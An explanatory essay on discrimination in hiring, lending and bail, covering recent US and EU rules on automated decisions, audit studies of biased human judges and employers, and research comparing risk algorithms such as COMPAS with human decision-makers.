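Since October 2025, California's regulations have explicitly applied its existing discrimination law to automated hiring. Whether a company tested for bias is relevant evidence in a lawsuit, as are how recent and thorough the tests were and what the company did about the results. Employers must keep the data from these systems for four years. From January 2027, separate privacy rules will require businesses to notify people before using automated technology for significant decisions such as hiring and lending, and often to let them opt out.

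Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and specifically from using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected group.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. As first written, it required developers and users of AI in important decisions to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, including disparate impact. Most users also had to carry out yearly impact assessments. The legislature later postponed the law's start from February to June 30, 2026, to allow time for revisions. In December 2025, Trump criticized the law in an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The 2024 text may not describe what Colorado companies have to do now.

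### The European Union

European discrimination law follows steps similar to those in American law. A neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. These rules already apply to software, but enforcement usually depends on someone suspecting discrimination and complaining.

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It classes systems as high-risk if they are used for purposes such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. *Article 10* requires the companies that develop these systems to examine their data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also be relevant and sufficiently representative. Other articles require human oversight and record-keeping.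 The Act doesn't specify a fairness metric or an acceptable gap between groups, so a developer could meet these duties using any of the rival definitions, as long as the system doesn't break discrimination law.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system on the market by the new date that applies to it is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterward, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A vendor could therefore sell a hiring tool in 2027 and keep selling the same version for years without meeting the duties.

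The same regulation makes it easier to test for bias. European privacy law normally restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion and health. The original Act let developers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. A new Article 4a, which already applies, extends this permission to companies that use those systems and to developers and users of other AI. It doesn't require these additional companies to test for bias.

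The conditions are strict. A company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not suffice. It must limit access, keep other parties from seeing the data, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The ban on outside access could make it hard to hire an outside auditor. The deletion rule suits a correction made during training better than group thresholds, because thresholds would require knowing the ethnicity of every new applicant for as long as the system runs.

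### Measuring groups without using group data

An employer needs data on race to compare selection rates across racial groups, but it could also use the data to discriminate. American lenders must collect data on race for mortgages but generally may not ask about it for other loans, so auditors of those loans have to estimate applicants' race.

In December 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to end a 1966 rule that required companies with at least 100 employees to report the race and sex of their workers each year (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). Its chair, Andrea Lucas, had argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate to diversify their workforce (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal replied that employers and investigators need demographic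 data to test for disparate impact, according to Seyfarth. The reports covered employees, not applicants, so employers can still audit their hiring software, but the agency loses a way of deciding which employers to investigate.

Lucas's argument is stronger for human managers than for models. A manager who never sees a report on race may be less tempted to hire by race. A model can reconstruct race from other inputs, so deleting the records would leave the bias in place and keep an auditor from finding it.

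According to Barnes & Thornburg's *EEOC votes to scrap 60-year-old workforce demographic reporting requirements*, California requires large employers to report pay by race and sex and, since January 2026, to store the demographic data apart from personnel records. This is meant to keep the data out of decisions, and Europe's limits on access have a similar purpose. Separation makes it harder for a manager to look up an applicant's race, but an employer that sees a gap in its totals can still quietly favor one group to close it.

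## How biased are human decision-makers?

A recruiter who rejects an applicant because of her race breaks US law whatever the motive, but the motive affects what might change the recruiter's behavior. Economists distinguish preference-based discrimination, in which people dislike dealing with a group, from statistical discrimination, in which they know little about an individual and rely on the group's average. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, point out that people may also be wrong about the average. An employer who is mistaken about a group might stop discriminating after learning the facts, which would not change the mind of an employer who dislikes the group.

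### Why a gap does not reveal its cause

Suppose an employer predicts each applicant's productivity by averaging a test score with the average productivity of the applicant's group, which is a sensible method if the two are equally informative. Group B averages 50, and the employer hires anyone from group B with a predicted productivity of at least 60. An applicant from group B therefore needs a test score of 70, since (70 + 50)/2 = 60. Three different employers could each demand 80 from group A:

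| Employer's motive | Group A's true average | Average the employer assumes | Predicted productivity the employer requires | Test score needed | True productivity of people who just qualify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dislikes group A | 50 | 50 | 65 | 80 | 65 |
| Uses an accurate average | 40 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Uses a mistaken average | 50 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 65 |

An experiment with matched applications would find the same 10-point handicap at all three employers. An outcome test compares people who only just qualified. At the employer with the accurate average, they are equally productive in both groups. At the other two, those from group A are 5 points more productive than those from group B, so accurate averages can't explain the handicap, but the test doesn't show whether the cause is dislike or a mistake.

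Researchers have often overlooked the possibility that people discriminate because of mistaken beliefs. Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 papers on discrimination published in ten economics journals from 1990 to 2018. Of these, 49 tested whether discrimination came from preference or from beliefs, and only 7 tested whether the beliefs were wrong.

In their own experiment, participants acting as employers offered wages to workers who had answered a set of questions. The employers knew details such as each worker's nationality, sex and age, but not how well the worker had done. They offered Americans less than Indians, although the Americans had done at least as well. Under a standard outcome test, this would have looked like dislike of Americans. But when the researchers asked the employers what they expected, the employers wrongly thought Americans had done much worse, and this belief explained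 most of the gap. After seeing the true averages, employers changed their offers in the direction the averages supported.

Mistaken beliefs may also affect bail decisions. In the 2017 working paper *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Yang ran an outcome test on judges in Miami and Philadelphia. Among defendants whom judges only just released, the rate of rearrest before the case ended was 19.8 percentage points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants, so the judges had accepted more risk from white defendants. The researchers suspect exaggerated stereotypes more than hostility, partly because bias was greatest among the least experienced part-time judges. They found similar bias among Black and white judges, but those estimates were very imprecise.

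### Employers and names

In the best-known correspondence audit of employers, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés, usually four per job. They randomly assigned white-coded and Black-coded names to the résumés. Those with white-coded names drew 50% more callbacks, about one for every 10 résumés sent, compared with one for every 15 with Black-coded names. A white-coded name raised the callback rate as much as eight more years of experience did.

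Stronger résumés widened the racial gap in callbacks, raising them by nearly 30% for white-coded names but by less for Black-coded ones. This counts against the theory that employers use race to fill in missing information, because more information should then make race matter less. Some recruiters may have stopped reading a résumé when they saw the name. Employers that advertised themselves as "Equal Opportunity Employers" discriminated as much as others did.

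Bertrand and Mullainathan used birth records to test a common objection, that employers may have responded to class because names such as Lakisha also suggest a poorer background. They found little relationship between a name's callback rate and the education of mothers who chose it. The later and much larger experiment that Bommasani's team reanalyzed also found no clear differences among first names of the same race and sex.

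For the experiment in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs to 108 of the largest US companies. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with white-coded names and 23.0% of those with Black-coded names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the rate for Black-coded names.

The fall from 50% to 9% exaggerates the change between the two experiments because both figures are relative to the callback rate for applicants with Black-sounding names. Bertrand and Mullainathan found a gap of about 3 percentage points, which was large in relative terms because few employers called anyone back. Contact rates in the newer experiment were nearly three times as high, so the same gap would have been a smaller percentage. The companies also differed, and very large ones may discriminate less than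 others.

The gap varied widely between companies. Kline and colleagues estimate that the worst fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. That implies a gap of roughly 5 percentage points at those companies and a little over 1 point at the rest. The researchers identified 23 companies that very probably discriminated against Black applicants, using a method that should wrongly flag about one company in a list of that length. These 23 accounted for nearly 40% of the lost contacts. Car dealers and repairers, general retailers and restaurants were overrepresented among them.

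The average was even more misleading for gender, because some companies favored men and others favored women, yet employers overall contacted both at almost exactly the same rate. Clothing stores, for example, tended to favor women. Applicants over 40 were contacted 0.6 percentage points less often than younger ones.

Companies that handled recruiting centrally had much smaller racial gaps, which suggests that procedures matter, though they may differ from the others in other ways. Some of the 108 companies may have used software to screen applicants. But gaps varied little with the vendor that ran a company's hiring website, so Kline and colleagues doubt that screening algorithms explain the differences between companies.

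These experiments measure only the first response to an application. They don't show who would have been hired, or how much discrimination real job seekers avoid by applying elsewhere.

### Change over time, and other groups and countries

Racial discrimination in American hiring had not clearly declined by the mid-2010s. *Meta-analysis of field experiments shows no change in racial discrimination in hiring* (Quillian, Pager and colleagues, 2017) combined 28 experiments covering 55,842 applications. In those since 1989, white applicants received 36% more callbacks than Black applicants and 24% more than Latino applicants. The gap between white and Black applicants did not change over 25 years, but there was modest evidence that the gap for Latinos had narrowed. Kline's later study found a smaller percentage difference, but this is not good evidence of a decline, since other recent experiments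 had found gaps of 2.4 and 2.6 percentage points, close to Kline's 2.1.

Other rich countries are not obviously fairer than the United States. A second meta-analysis, *Do some countries discriminate more than others?* (Quillian, Heath and colleagues, 2019), covered 97 experiments and more than 200,000 applications. It found discrimination against nonwhite applicants in every country it examined. Discrimination was highest in France, followed by Sweden, and the United States was among the countries with less.

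*The State of Hiring Discrimination* (2023), by Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert, extended the comparison to ten grounds of discrimination, using experiments published from 2005 to 2020. Employers discriminated about as severely against applicants who were disabled, older or less physically attractive as against ethnic minorities. Ethnic discrimination had declined in Europe, but the other grounds showed no clear trend. Most audits of software cover only race and sex, so they would miss bias on some of the grounds where humans discriminate most.

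### Bail judges in New York

Researchers can't send fictitious defendants to court, so they study real ones, who differ in more than race. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) used the New York records and the method for handling selective labels described earlier. Judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants, a raw gap of 7.2 percentage points. Comparing only cases from the same court and period reduced the gap to 6.8 points.

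Part of this gap reflects a higher estimated rate of misconduct among Black defendants. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, the gap was 4.2 points in favor of white defendants, which is 62% of the 6.8-point gap and 58% of the raw one. This was the lowest of the three main estimates. The other two were both 5.4 points, or 79% of the 6.8-point gap.

The result depends on estimating what jailed defendants would have done if released, but the estimate would have to be far off to erase the gap. With the white misconduct rate at 34.6%, the Black rate would have to be about 52%, and the researchers' highest estimate is 43.6%. Uneven policing could also distort the result, as it could in the team's audit of an algorithm.

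Some of the 4.2-point gap arises even when judges treat otherwise identical defendants alike. If the police arrest Black people more readily, a judge who weighs everyone's criminal record by the same rule will still jail more Black defendants than white defendants of equal risk. Adjusting for criminal record, charge and other case details reduced the gap by 0.7 points. A further analysis, based on a model of how judges decide, found evidence of both racial bias and accurate statistical discrimination.

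The researchers estimate that 87% of judges favored white defendants over others of equal risk, though the size of the gap varied widely. Judges with larger gaps in the first half of their cases also tended to have larger gaps in the second half. Newly appointed judges had smaller gaps than their colleagues, whereas in Miami and Philadelphia inexperienced judges were more biased. The studies measured different things, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but together they give little reason to expect experience alone to eliminate bias.

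### Noise

Two judges can treat Black and white defendants equally and still be unfair if one releases 90% of defendants and the other releases 50% of a similar group. Psychologists call this noise, meaning unwanted variation in decisions about like cases. Bias is an error in a consistent direction, while noise is scatter. For estimates of a number, the two add up:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

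Here bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose an applicant's true risk of default is 20%, and two loan officers estimate it at 15% and 35%. Their average is 25%, so the bias is 5 points, and each estimate is 10 points from that average, so the noise is 10 points. The squared errors are 25 and 225, and their average, 125, is the sum of the squared bias (25) and the squared noise (100). If the bank used the average of the two estimates, it would remove the noise but still overestimate the risk by 5 points.

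In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe an insurance company that asked its underwriters to set prices for the same cases independently. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%. The typical difference was 55%; for example, one might set a price of $9,500 and another $16,700.

The bail records also show noise, in that a defendant's chance of release depends partly on which judge hears the case. New York assigns judges almost at random, and Arnold and colleagues found that being assigned a judge who is 5 percentage points more lenient raises a defendant's chance of release by about 4.8 points, slightly more than the 4.2-point racial gap.

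Noise is easy to miss in a fairness audit. If it affects both groups equally, it creates no gap between their average outcomes, and no individual can see how another judge would have decided their case. Removing noise would not remove bias. If every judge in New York adopted one policy with the average judge's racial gap, outcomes would no longer depend on which judge heard the case, but the racial gap would remain.

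### Training people

Employers often respond to evidence of bias with training, especially on implicit bias, meaning associations people hold without endorsing them. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (2019), by Forscher, Lai and colleagues, combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. The procedures could shift scores on tests of implicit bias, but usually by less than 0.3 standard deviations, and changes in behavior were trivial. The shifts may not last either. In two earlier experiments by Lai and colleagues with 6,321 people, nine techniques immediately reduced implicit racial preferences, but none still had an effect hours or days later.

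*The Mixed Effects of Online Diversity Training* (2019), by Chang, Milkman and colleagues, tested a brief online course on 3,016 employees of a global company and tracked workplace decisions for up to 20 weeks. The course improved attitudes toward women among groups that had been less supportive of them, but did not change those groups' behavior. Behavior changed only slightly, and only among groups that already strongly supported women.

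Giving people accurate facts about a group looks more promising when bias comes from a mistaken belief, as in Bohren's experiment. But that experiment measured wage offers made immediately afterward in an artificial task, and a real employer may not have reliable group averages to give its recruiters.

### Hiding information

An employer can hide an applicant's group from recruiters. Goldin and Rouse's *Orchestrating Impartiality* (2000) studied American orchestras that began to audition musicians behind a screen. They estimated that the screen raised a woman's chance of advancing from certain preliminary rounds by 50%. But some of their estimates were very imprecise, and in semifinal rounds the screen seemed to lower women's chances.

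Results for anonymous job applications are mixed. Åslund and Skans evaluated a trial in Gothenburg, Sweden, where anonymous applications helped both women and people of non-Western origin get interviews. Women also received more job offers, but people of non-Western origin did not, perhaps because employers could discriminate once they met the applicants.

Anonymous résumés backfired in a French trial that Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon describe in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (2015). The public employment service randomly chose whether each participating company would receive résumés with or without names. With names, about 1 in 10 minority candidates and 1 in 8 majority candidates got an interview. Without names, the figures were about 1 in 22 and 1 in 6, so the gap grew from about 2.5 percentage points to about 12.

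The companies had volunteered, so they were probably less prejudiced than most. When they could see that a candidate belonged to a minority, they seem to have made allowances for weaknesses such as gaps in employment. Hiding the name prevented this. Anonymity might still help at companies that discriminate against minorities, but those companies are less likely to volunteer.

Hiding other information can also increase discrimination. Many American states and cities have "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. The laws aim to help people with records, and supporters hoped they would also reduce racial gaps in employment. For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), Agan and Starr sent about 15,000 fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after such laws took effect. At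 companies that had to remove the question, white applicants' advantage in callbacks over similar Black applicants rose from 7% to 43%. These employers apparently guessed from race instead, and Agan and Starr think the employers overestimated the real difference in conviction rates.

### Changing the procedure

Structured interviews restrict how recruiters use information without hiding it from them. Interviewers ask every candidate the same job-related questions and score each answer on a fixed scale. According to a 2022 review by Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, structured interview scores correlate at 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured interviews. If scores and performance follow a bell curve, an employer who hired the higher scorer of two random candidates would pick the better worker about 64% of the time with structured interviews and 56% with unstructured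 ones.

Structured interviews also have a somewhat smaller racial gap in scores. White candidates outscore Black candidates by about a quarter of a standard deviation in structured interviews and about a third in unstructured ones. These figures come from different employers and jobs, so structure may not explain the whole difference. Still, the evidence for structured interviews is better than for implicit-bias training, and they also better predict who will do the job well.

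A court could go further and constrain the decisions themselves. Arnold and colleagues simulated quotas that required judges to release white and Black defendants of equal estimated risk at the same rate. Applying the quotas only to the most discriminatory judges reduced the average racial gap by 36%, and applying them to every judge nearly eliminated it. Quotas based on raw release rates produced a small gap in favor of Black defendants because they did not adjust for the difference in estimated misconduct. Either kind of quota would require judges to consider race, which the Constitution rarely allows.

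## Are machines more or less biased than the people they replace?

To find out whether software would be less biased than judges and recruiters, researchers need to compare them on the same task. Evidence that the people are biased isn't enough, and many comparisons don't use the same task. For example, Kline's team found a racial gap of 2.1 points at large US companies. Most of the LLMs in Gao's hiring audit had smaller gaps in the opposite direction, but the two audits used different jobs, résumés and acceptance rates.

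### What a fair comparison needs

To compare bias, the person and the machine should decide the same cases and select the same share of people, because the gap between groups depends on the threshold as well as the scores. With the lending model's calibrated scores from earlier, a threshold of 50% refuses half of group A and a fifth of group B, a gap of 30 percentage points in favor of group B. A threshold of 10% refuses all of group A and still a fifth of group B, which widens the gap to 80 points. A researcher who compared a strict loan officer with a lenient model could therefore mistake the officer's strictness for bias.

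The person and the algorithm should also have the same information, or the researcher should know how much any extra information helps. This is hard to arrange in court because an algorithm can learn from far more past cases than any judge, while the judge sees the defendant and hears the lawyers. The researcher also needs outcomes for people who were refused, and those outcomes must cover everything the decision is meant to achieve. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, warn that a judge passing sentence considers remorse and blame as well as the risk of another crime. An algorithm that predicts reoffending better than the judge does not necessarily choose better sentences.

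Finally, comparing machines with people requires a test of bias that works for both. An audit that changes only the applicant's name will find no bias in any model that never sees names, even one that relies heavily on ZIP codes. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, propose comparing people at equal risk instead. They estimate each person's risk from all the available information, compare how often people with the same estimated risk get each decision, and calculate how far errors in the estimates could change the result.

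Researchers compared frisk rates by race in 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City from 2008 to 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people, and 1.7% of frisks turned up a weapon. The usual method, which compares people who are alike in every recorded respect, reduced the gaps to 3 or 4 percentage points. But the records included "furtive movements", which correlated with race and did little to predict who had a weapon. Among people with the same estimated risk of carrying a weapon, the frisk rate was about 15 percentage points higher for Black and Hispanic people than for white people. These risk estimates could be wrong, because the researchers knew only what officers found on the people they frisked. The gaps remained large even when the researchers allowed for an average error of half the 1.7% rate.

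### Judges and an algorithm in New York

Bail in New York is a good test because state law allows judges to consider only whether the defendant will return to court. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, obtained records of 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm to predict missed court dates from each defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, without using race.

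Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm put in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56.3% missed a court date, compared with 15.2% of all released defendants. The judges might have known the risk and accepted it, so the researchers compared strict judges with lenient ones. Cases reach judges almost at random, so if strict judges rank defendants well, the extra people they jail should be the riskiest of those lenient judges would release. Instead, they came from the whole range of risk. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, the stricter ones jailed 13.0 percentage points more of their defendants and had 18.7% fewer missed court dates. Jailing people in order of predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction while raising the share jailed by only 6.3 points.

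This part of the analysis avoids the problem of selective labels because it only involves jailing people whom lenient judges released, and their outcomes are known. Replacing the judges' decisions entirely would also mean releasing people they had jailed, so the researchers estimated the missing outcomes for these people from released defendants with similar records. By this estimate, the algorithm could reduce missed court dates by about 25% while jailing the same number of people, or jail about 42% fewer people without increasing missed court dates. In national data on 151,461 felony defendants, where the outcome included new arrests, the corresponding figures were 18.8% and 24.5%.

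The estimates are too optimistic if judges jailed some of these people for good reasons that aren't in the records. Kleinberg and colleagues found broadly similar results even under fairly extreme assumptions about such reasons. They also trained a second algorithm to predict judges' decisions, then simulated releasing defendants in order of how likely it predicted judges were to release them. This produced much better results than the judges' actual decisions. Whatever led judges to depart from their usual pattern, such as mood or a defendant's appearance, apparently made their decisions worse.

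The simulated policy also reduced the percentage of jailed defendants who were Black or Hispanic. Kleinberg and colleagues say this of an "appropriately done" re-ranking, so a well-designed policy can achieve it, but an accurate algorithm won't necessarily do so. The percentage also doesn't measure whether the policy treats defendants of equal risk equally.

The two New York estimates by Arnold and colleagues come closer to measuring that. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, white defendants' advantage in release rates was 4.2 percentage points with judges and 7.9 with the algorithm. The figures are reasonably comparable because the team used the same court records, definition of misconduct and general method for jailed defendants, and set the algorithm to release as many people as the judges did. By this measure, the algorithm was more biased than the judges. The size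 of the difference is less certain, because other assumptions raise the judges' gap to 5.4 points and might change the algorithm's gap too.

A smaller gap isn't always fairer, though, because random decisions have no racial gap. Suppose a court followed this algorithm in half of its cases and held a lottery in the other half, releasing 73% of defendants each time. Its gap would be about 4 points, close to the judges', but it would jail more harmless people and release more risky ones than the algorithm alone. Judges are inconsistent too, which may explain some of their apparent advantage. I would want to compare accuracy as well as the gap before calling either one fairer.

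Kleinberg's and Arnold's results are compatible because the two teams measured different things. Kleinberg's team predicted missed court dates and counted who ended up in jail. Arnold's team predicted both missed court dates and new arrests, and compared defendants who would behave alike. When Arnold's team later adjusted the inputs of a similar model, the racial gap in its scores disappeared with little loss of accuracy. Developers can evidently use much the same court records to build an algorithm with a large racial gap or one without it.

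### Laypeople and COMPAS

Some algorithms predict no better than untrained people. Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) describes an experiment in which Julia Dressel and Hany Farid recruited people online to read short descriptions of 1,000 real defendants from the COMPAS data and predict who would reoffend within two years. The descriptions gave each defendant's sex, age and criminal history. When the researchers pooled the answers for each defendant, people were right 67% of the time and COMPAS 65.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. A formula that used only age and the number of prior convictions did as well as COMPAS.

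People and COMPAS also made similar errors. Pacific Standard's *Does Big Data Belong in Courtrooms?* reports that both had false positive rates close to 40% for Black defendants and lower rates for white defendants. The participants showed this gap even though the descriptions they read did not mention race.

The company behind COMPAS, equivant, disputed Dressel and Farid's statement that the tool used 137 inputs. Its *Official Response to Science Advances* says that most of these describe defendants' needs and don't affect the risk score. That makes the tie look less embarrassing for COMPAS but doesn't change the result.

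Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment with the same data and got nearly the same result. They then tried three other datasets, and the algorithms did better than people on all three. Across the four experiments, 645 people made 32,250 predictions. Two of the datasets covered Broward County defendants. The table shows the share of correct predictions. I added the last row, which is for someone who predicts that nobody will be rearrested.

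| | Any rearrest (base rate 48%) | Violent rearrest (base rate 11%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, told after each answer whether they were right | 64% | 83% |
| People, not told | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| The researchers' own statistical model | 68% | 89% |
| Always predicting no rearrest | 52% | 89% |

Dressel and Farid helped participants in the original experiment by telling them after every answer whether it was correct, so they could learn how common reoffending was. Without this feedback, Lin's participants greatly overestimated the risk of violence, even though the instructions repeatedly gave them the base rate. The near-even base rate in the original data also helped, since people who guess that about half of defendants will reoffend won't be far off. That base rate was probably too high, because the data came from the ProPublica files with the follow-up error.

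The last row shows why accuracy is a poor measure when an outcome is rare. Lin and colleagues therefore also tested how well people and algorithms ranked defendants by risk, using records from two other states and a risk tool called the LSI-R. Some participants saw ten extra facts about each person, such as whether a drinking problem interfered with work. In one state, where 9% of people returned to prison, the half that these participants rated riskiest contained 58% of those who returned, compared with 50% for a half picked at random. The figure was 74% for the LSI-R and 80% for the researchers' statistical model. In the other state the figures were closer, at 57% for participants, 62% for the LSI-R and 66% for the model. The extra facts improved the model's rankings but made little difference to people's.

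Real courts look more like Lin's harder conditions. Judges get a lot of information, much of it irrelevant, and they seldom learn what happened to the people they sentenced. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a study in which New Jersey judges recorded predictions for 960 defendants in the late 1970s. Those predictions had a correlation of only about 0.2 with reoffending over the next 20 years. So the original tie probably overstates how good human judgment is in practice. But Lin's experiments are about accuracy, and a more accurate ranking can still have a large racial gap.

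Dressel was not persuaded that the algorithms' advantage mattered much. She told Yale Scientific that accuracy below 70% was still "really low" when mistakes do so much harm. This is a good reason to be careful about jailing anyone on a prediction, but not a reason to prefer judges to software.

### A lender that approved everyone for a month

*Human–Algorithmic Bias* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies an Asian lender whose staff decided by hand on applications for small loans, which averaged about $450. For one month the company approved every applicant, which avoided the problem of selective labels because the researchers could see whether each one repaid. The figures below come from an early version of the study, *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (2021), and may differ slightly from those in the published version.

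The staff favored women, and the researchers wanted to know whether this came from a preference for women or from a belief that men were worse borrowers. To tell the two apart, they used repeat applications. A belief about men in general should matter less once an evaluator has seen how a particular man repaid, while a preference for women should persist. The researchers fitted a model of the evaluators' decisions, with a separate term for each bias, to 311,200 applications and found both biases. They could then set either term to zero and simulate what the evaluators would have done without that bias in the month when everyone got a loan.

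They also trained an algorithm on the repayment records of approved borrowers, first with the real approvals and then with the approvals that less biased evaluators would have made. The table shows how many percentage points higher the approval rate for good borrowers was among women than among men.

| Biases in the evaluators' decisions | Evaluators | Algorithm trained on the loans they approved |
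| --- | --- | --- |
| Preference and belief | 9.7 | 7.5 |
| Belief only | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Preference only | 5.1 | 7.4 |
| Neither | 2.5 | 5.6 |

The algorithm inherited some bias but had a smaller gap than the actual evaluators, and its expected profit was about 11% higher. This may be because it learned from repayments rather than the evaluators' opinions. Their biases affected only which borrowers it could learn from. A model trained to copy their approvals would probably have copied more of the bias, as in the earlier example of a model trained on biased ratings of job candidates.

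Cleaning the training data removed only about a quarter of the algorithm's gap, from 7.5 to 5.6 points. The rest had some other source, perhaps that women on this platform generally repaid more reliably. Removing the evaluators' biases directly worked much better. Hu and colleagues therefore suggest using evaluators trained out of their biases for new applicants and an algorithm for returning ones. I doubt that training evaluators this way is practical, given how little bias training has changed behavior elsewhere. When the evaluators' biases were left in place, the algorithm had a smaller gap than they did for both new applicants (6.9 points versus 12.3) and returning ones (2.1 versus 5.1).

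The comparison has two weaknesses. The evaluators' results are simulated, because the company approved every applicant that month. The early version also doesn't report whether the algorithm and the evaluators approved the same share of applicants, and different approval rates could explain part of the difference in gaps.

### Finding and fixing bias

Even if a machine is as biased as the person it replaces, it may be easier to correct. Mullainathan argues this from his experience of co-writing both the Emily and Lakisha résumé experiment and the study of the health-care algorithm. The résumé experiment took months. The researchers had to invent résumés, fax them to employers, set up telephone numbers with voicemail and wait for calls. At the end they knew that employers discriminated on average, but not which ones. They audited the algorithm with statistics, which was equivalent to checking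 what it would do with each of hundreds of thousands of patients.

The algorithm was also easier to fix, and many health systems accepted the researchers' offer of free help in building one without the bias. Nobody has a comparable fix for recruiters. Mullainathan compares the algorithm to a camera that fails to register dark skin and the recruiters to a photographer who fails to notice dark-skinned people, and says the camera is much easier to fix.

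Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein (2020) argue more generally that discrimination is easier to detect in an algorithm than in a person. Whoever builds an algorithm has to specify what it predicts, which inputs it uses and which records it learns from, and an investigator can examine each of these choices. The investigator can also change one input and run the same case again. A recruiter who has just rejected Jamal can't judge the same résumé afresh under the name Greg, and she may not know why she rejected him.

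People also seem to notice bias more readily in software than in themselves. In experiments by Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (*People see more of their biases in algorithms*, 2024), participants made ratings and then saw ratings from an algorithm trained on theirs. They saw more bias in the algorithm's ratings than in their own, even when the two were the same, and were more willing to correct the algorithm's. An employer might use an algorithm trained on recruiters' decisions to show them a pattern they would deny if accused of it.

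The same tendency can also lead people to reject the less biased option. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, found that people judge risk assessments more harshly when they come from an algorithm, even if a human's assessments are equally accurate and equally biased. In a 2018 Pew survey that Ludwig and Mullainathan cite, 58% of American adults thought algorithms would always be biased, and 56% considered it unacceptable to use them for decisions such as parole. A court that gave up a biased tool for this reason could end up relying on judges who are more biased.

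### Why biased algorithms often stay that way

The argument that algorithms are easy to fix assumes that someone can inspect them and wants to fix them. Mullainathan says this argument depends on proper regulation, which he thought the United States lacked in 2019. He wanted companies to store the data behind their algorithms, as financial firms already store their records, and he wanted an agency with trained auditors to examine that data. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein also accept that algorithms, as people use them today, can increase the risk of discrimination.

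Outsiders seldom get the kind of access that made the health-care study possible. Many criminal risk tools are trade secrets, so a defendant can't challenge the score that helped put him in jail. Ludwig and Mullainathan note that this strains the constitutional right to confront one's accuser.

An algorithm's mistakes also spread further than a person's. A biased judge affects the cases in one courtroom, while the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk tool, is used in places where more than 66 million people live. Employers that share a vendor can all turn down the same applicant. A correction would spread just as widely, but someone has to make one that works. Amsterdam had full access to its own welfare model and wanted to fix it, yet the bias reversed when the city tried the corrected model on new applicants.

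Ludwig and Mullainathan think most of the disappointing results come from poorly built tools, not from anything inherent in machine learning. They say developers often predict one outcome when the decision-maker cares about several, ignore selective labels and so never properly test whether the tool beats the judges, and assume that people will simply follow the tool's advice. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a review that found 19 risk tools used in prisons and jails "moderate at best" at prediction. In Kentucky, Black and white defendants with the same Public Safety Assessment score had different crime rates, sometimes to the advantage of one group and sometimes of the other.

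These mistakes persist because the people who make them face few consequences. No rule stops a company from selling a tool it hasn't tested against the judges it is meant to help, and Ludwig and Mullainathan say that existing regulation gives developers and buyers only weak reasons to do better. The maker of the health-care algorithm cooperated once researchers showed it the problem, but a company that expects a lawsuit or lost sales might prefer not to look for one. The federal government's retreat from disparate impact has made it less likely to look instead.

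Ludwig and Mullainathan still conclude that algorithms are easier to improve than people. They have some stake in this, since they helped to develop a bail tool for New York City. But the tool also shows that algorithms need not be secret. They used machine learning to work out how much each fact about a defendant should count, then presented the result as a simple weighted sum that a user can follow. Kleinberg's bail study suggests that a simpler method can also keep most of the gains. Its machine-learning method achieved gains about 25% larger than a standard statistical formula would have, but the formula also beat the judges.

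## What happens when people and machines decide together?

Most commonly, software gives advice and a person decides, an arrangement that comparisons of judges with algorithms leave out. Bail judges can ignore a risk score, and recruiters can usually interview someone the software ranked low. Ideally, people add information the model lacks. A judge may learn, for example, that a defendant has threatened a witness, which a tool based on age and criminal record can't take into account.

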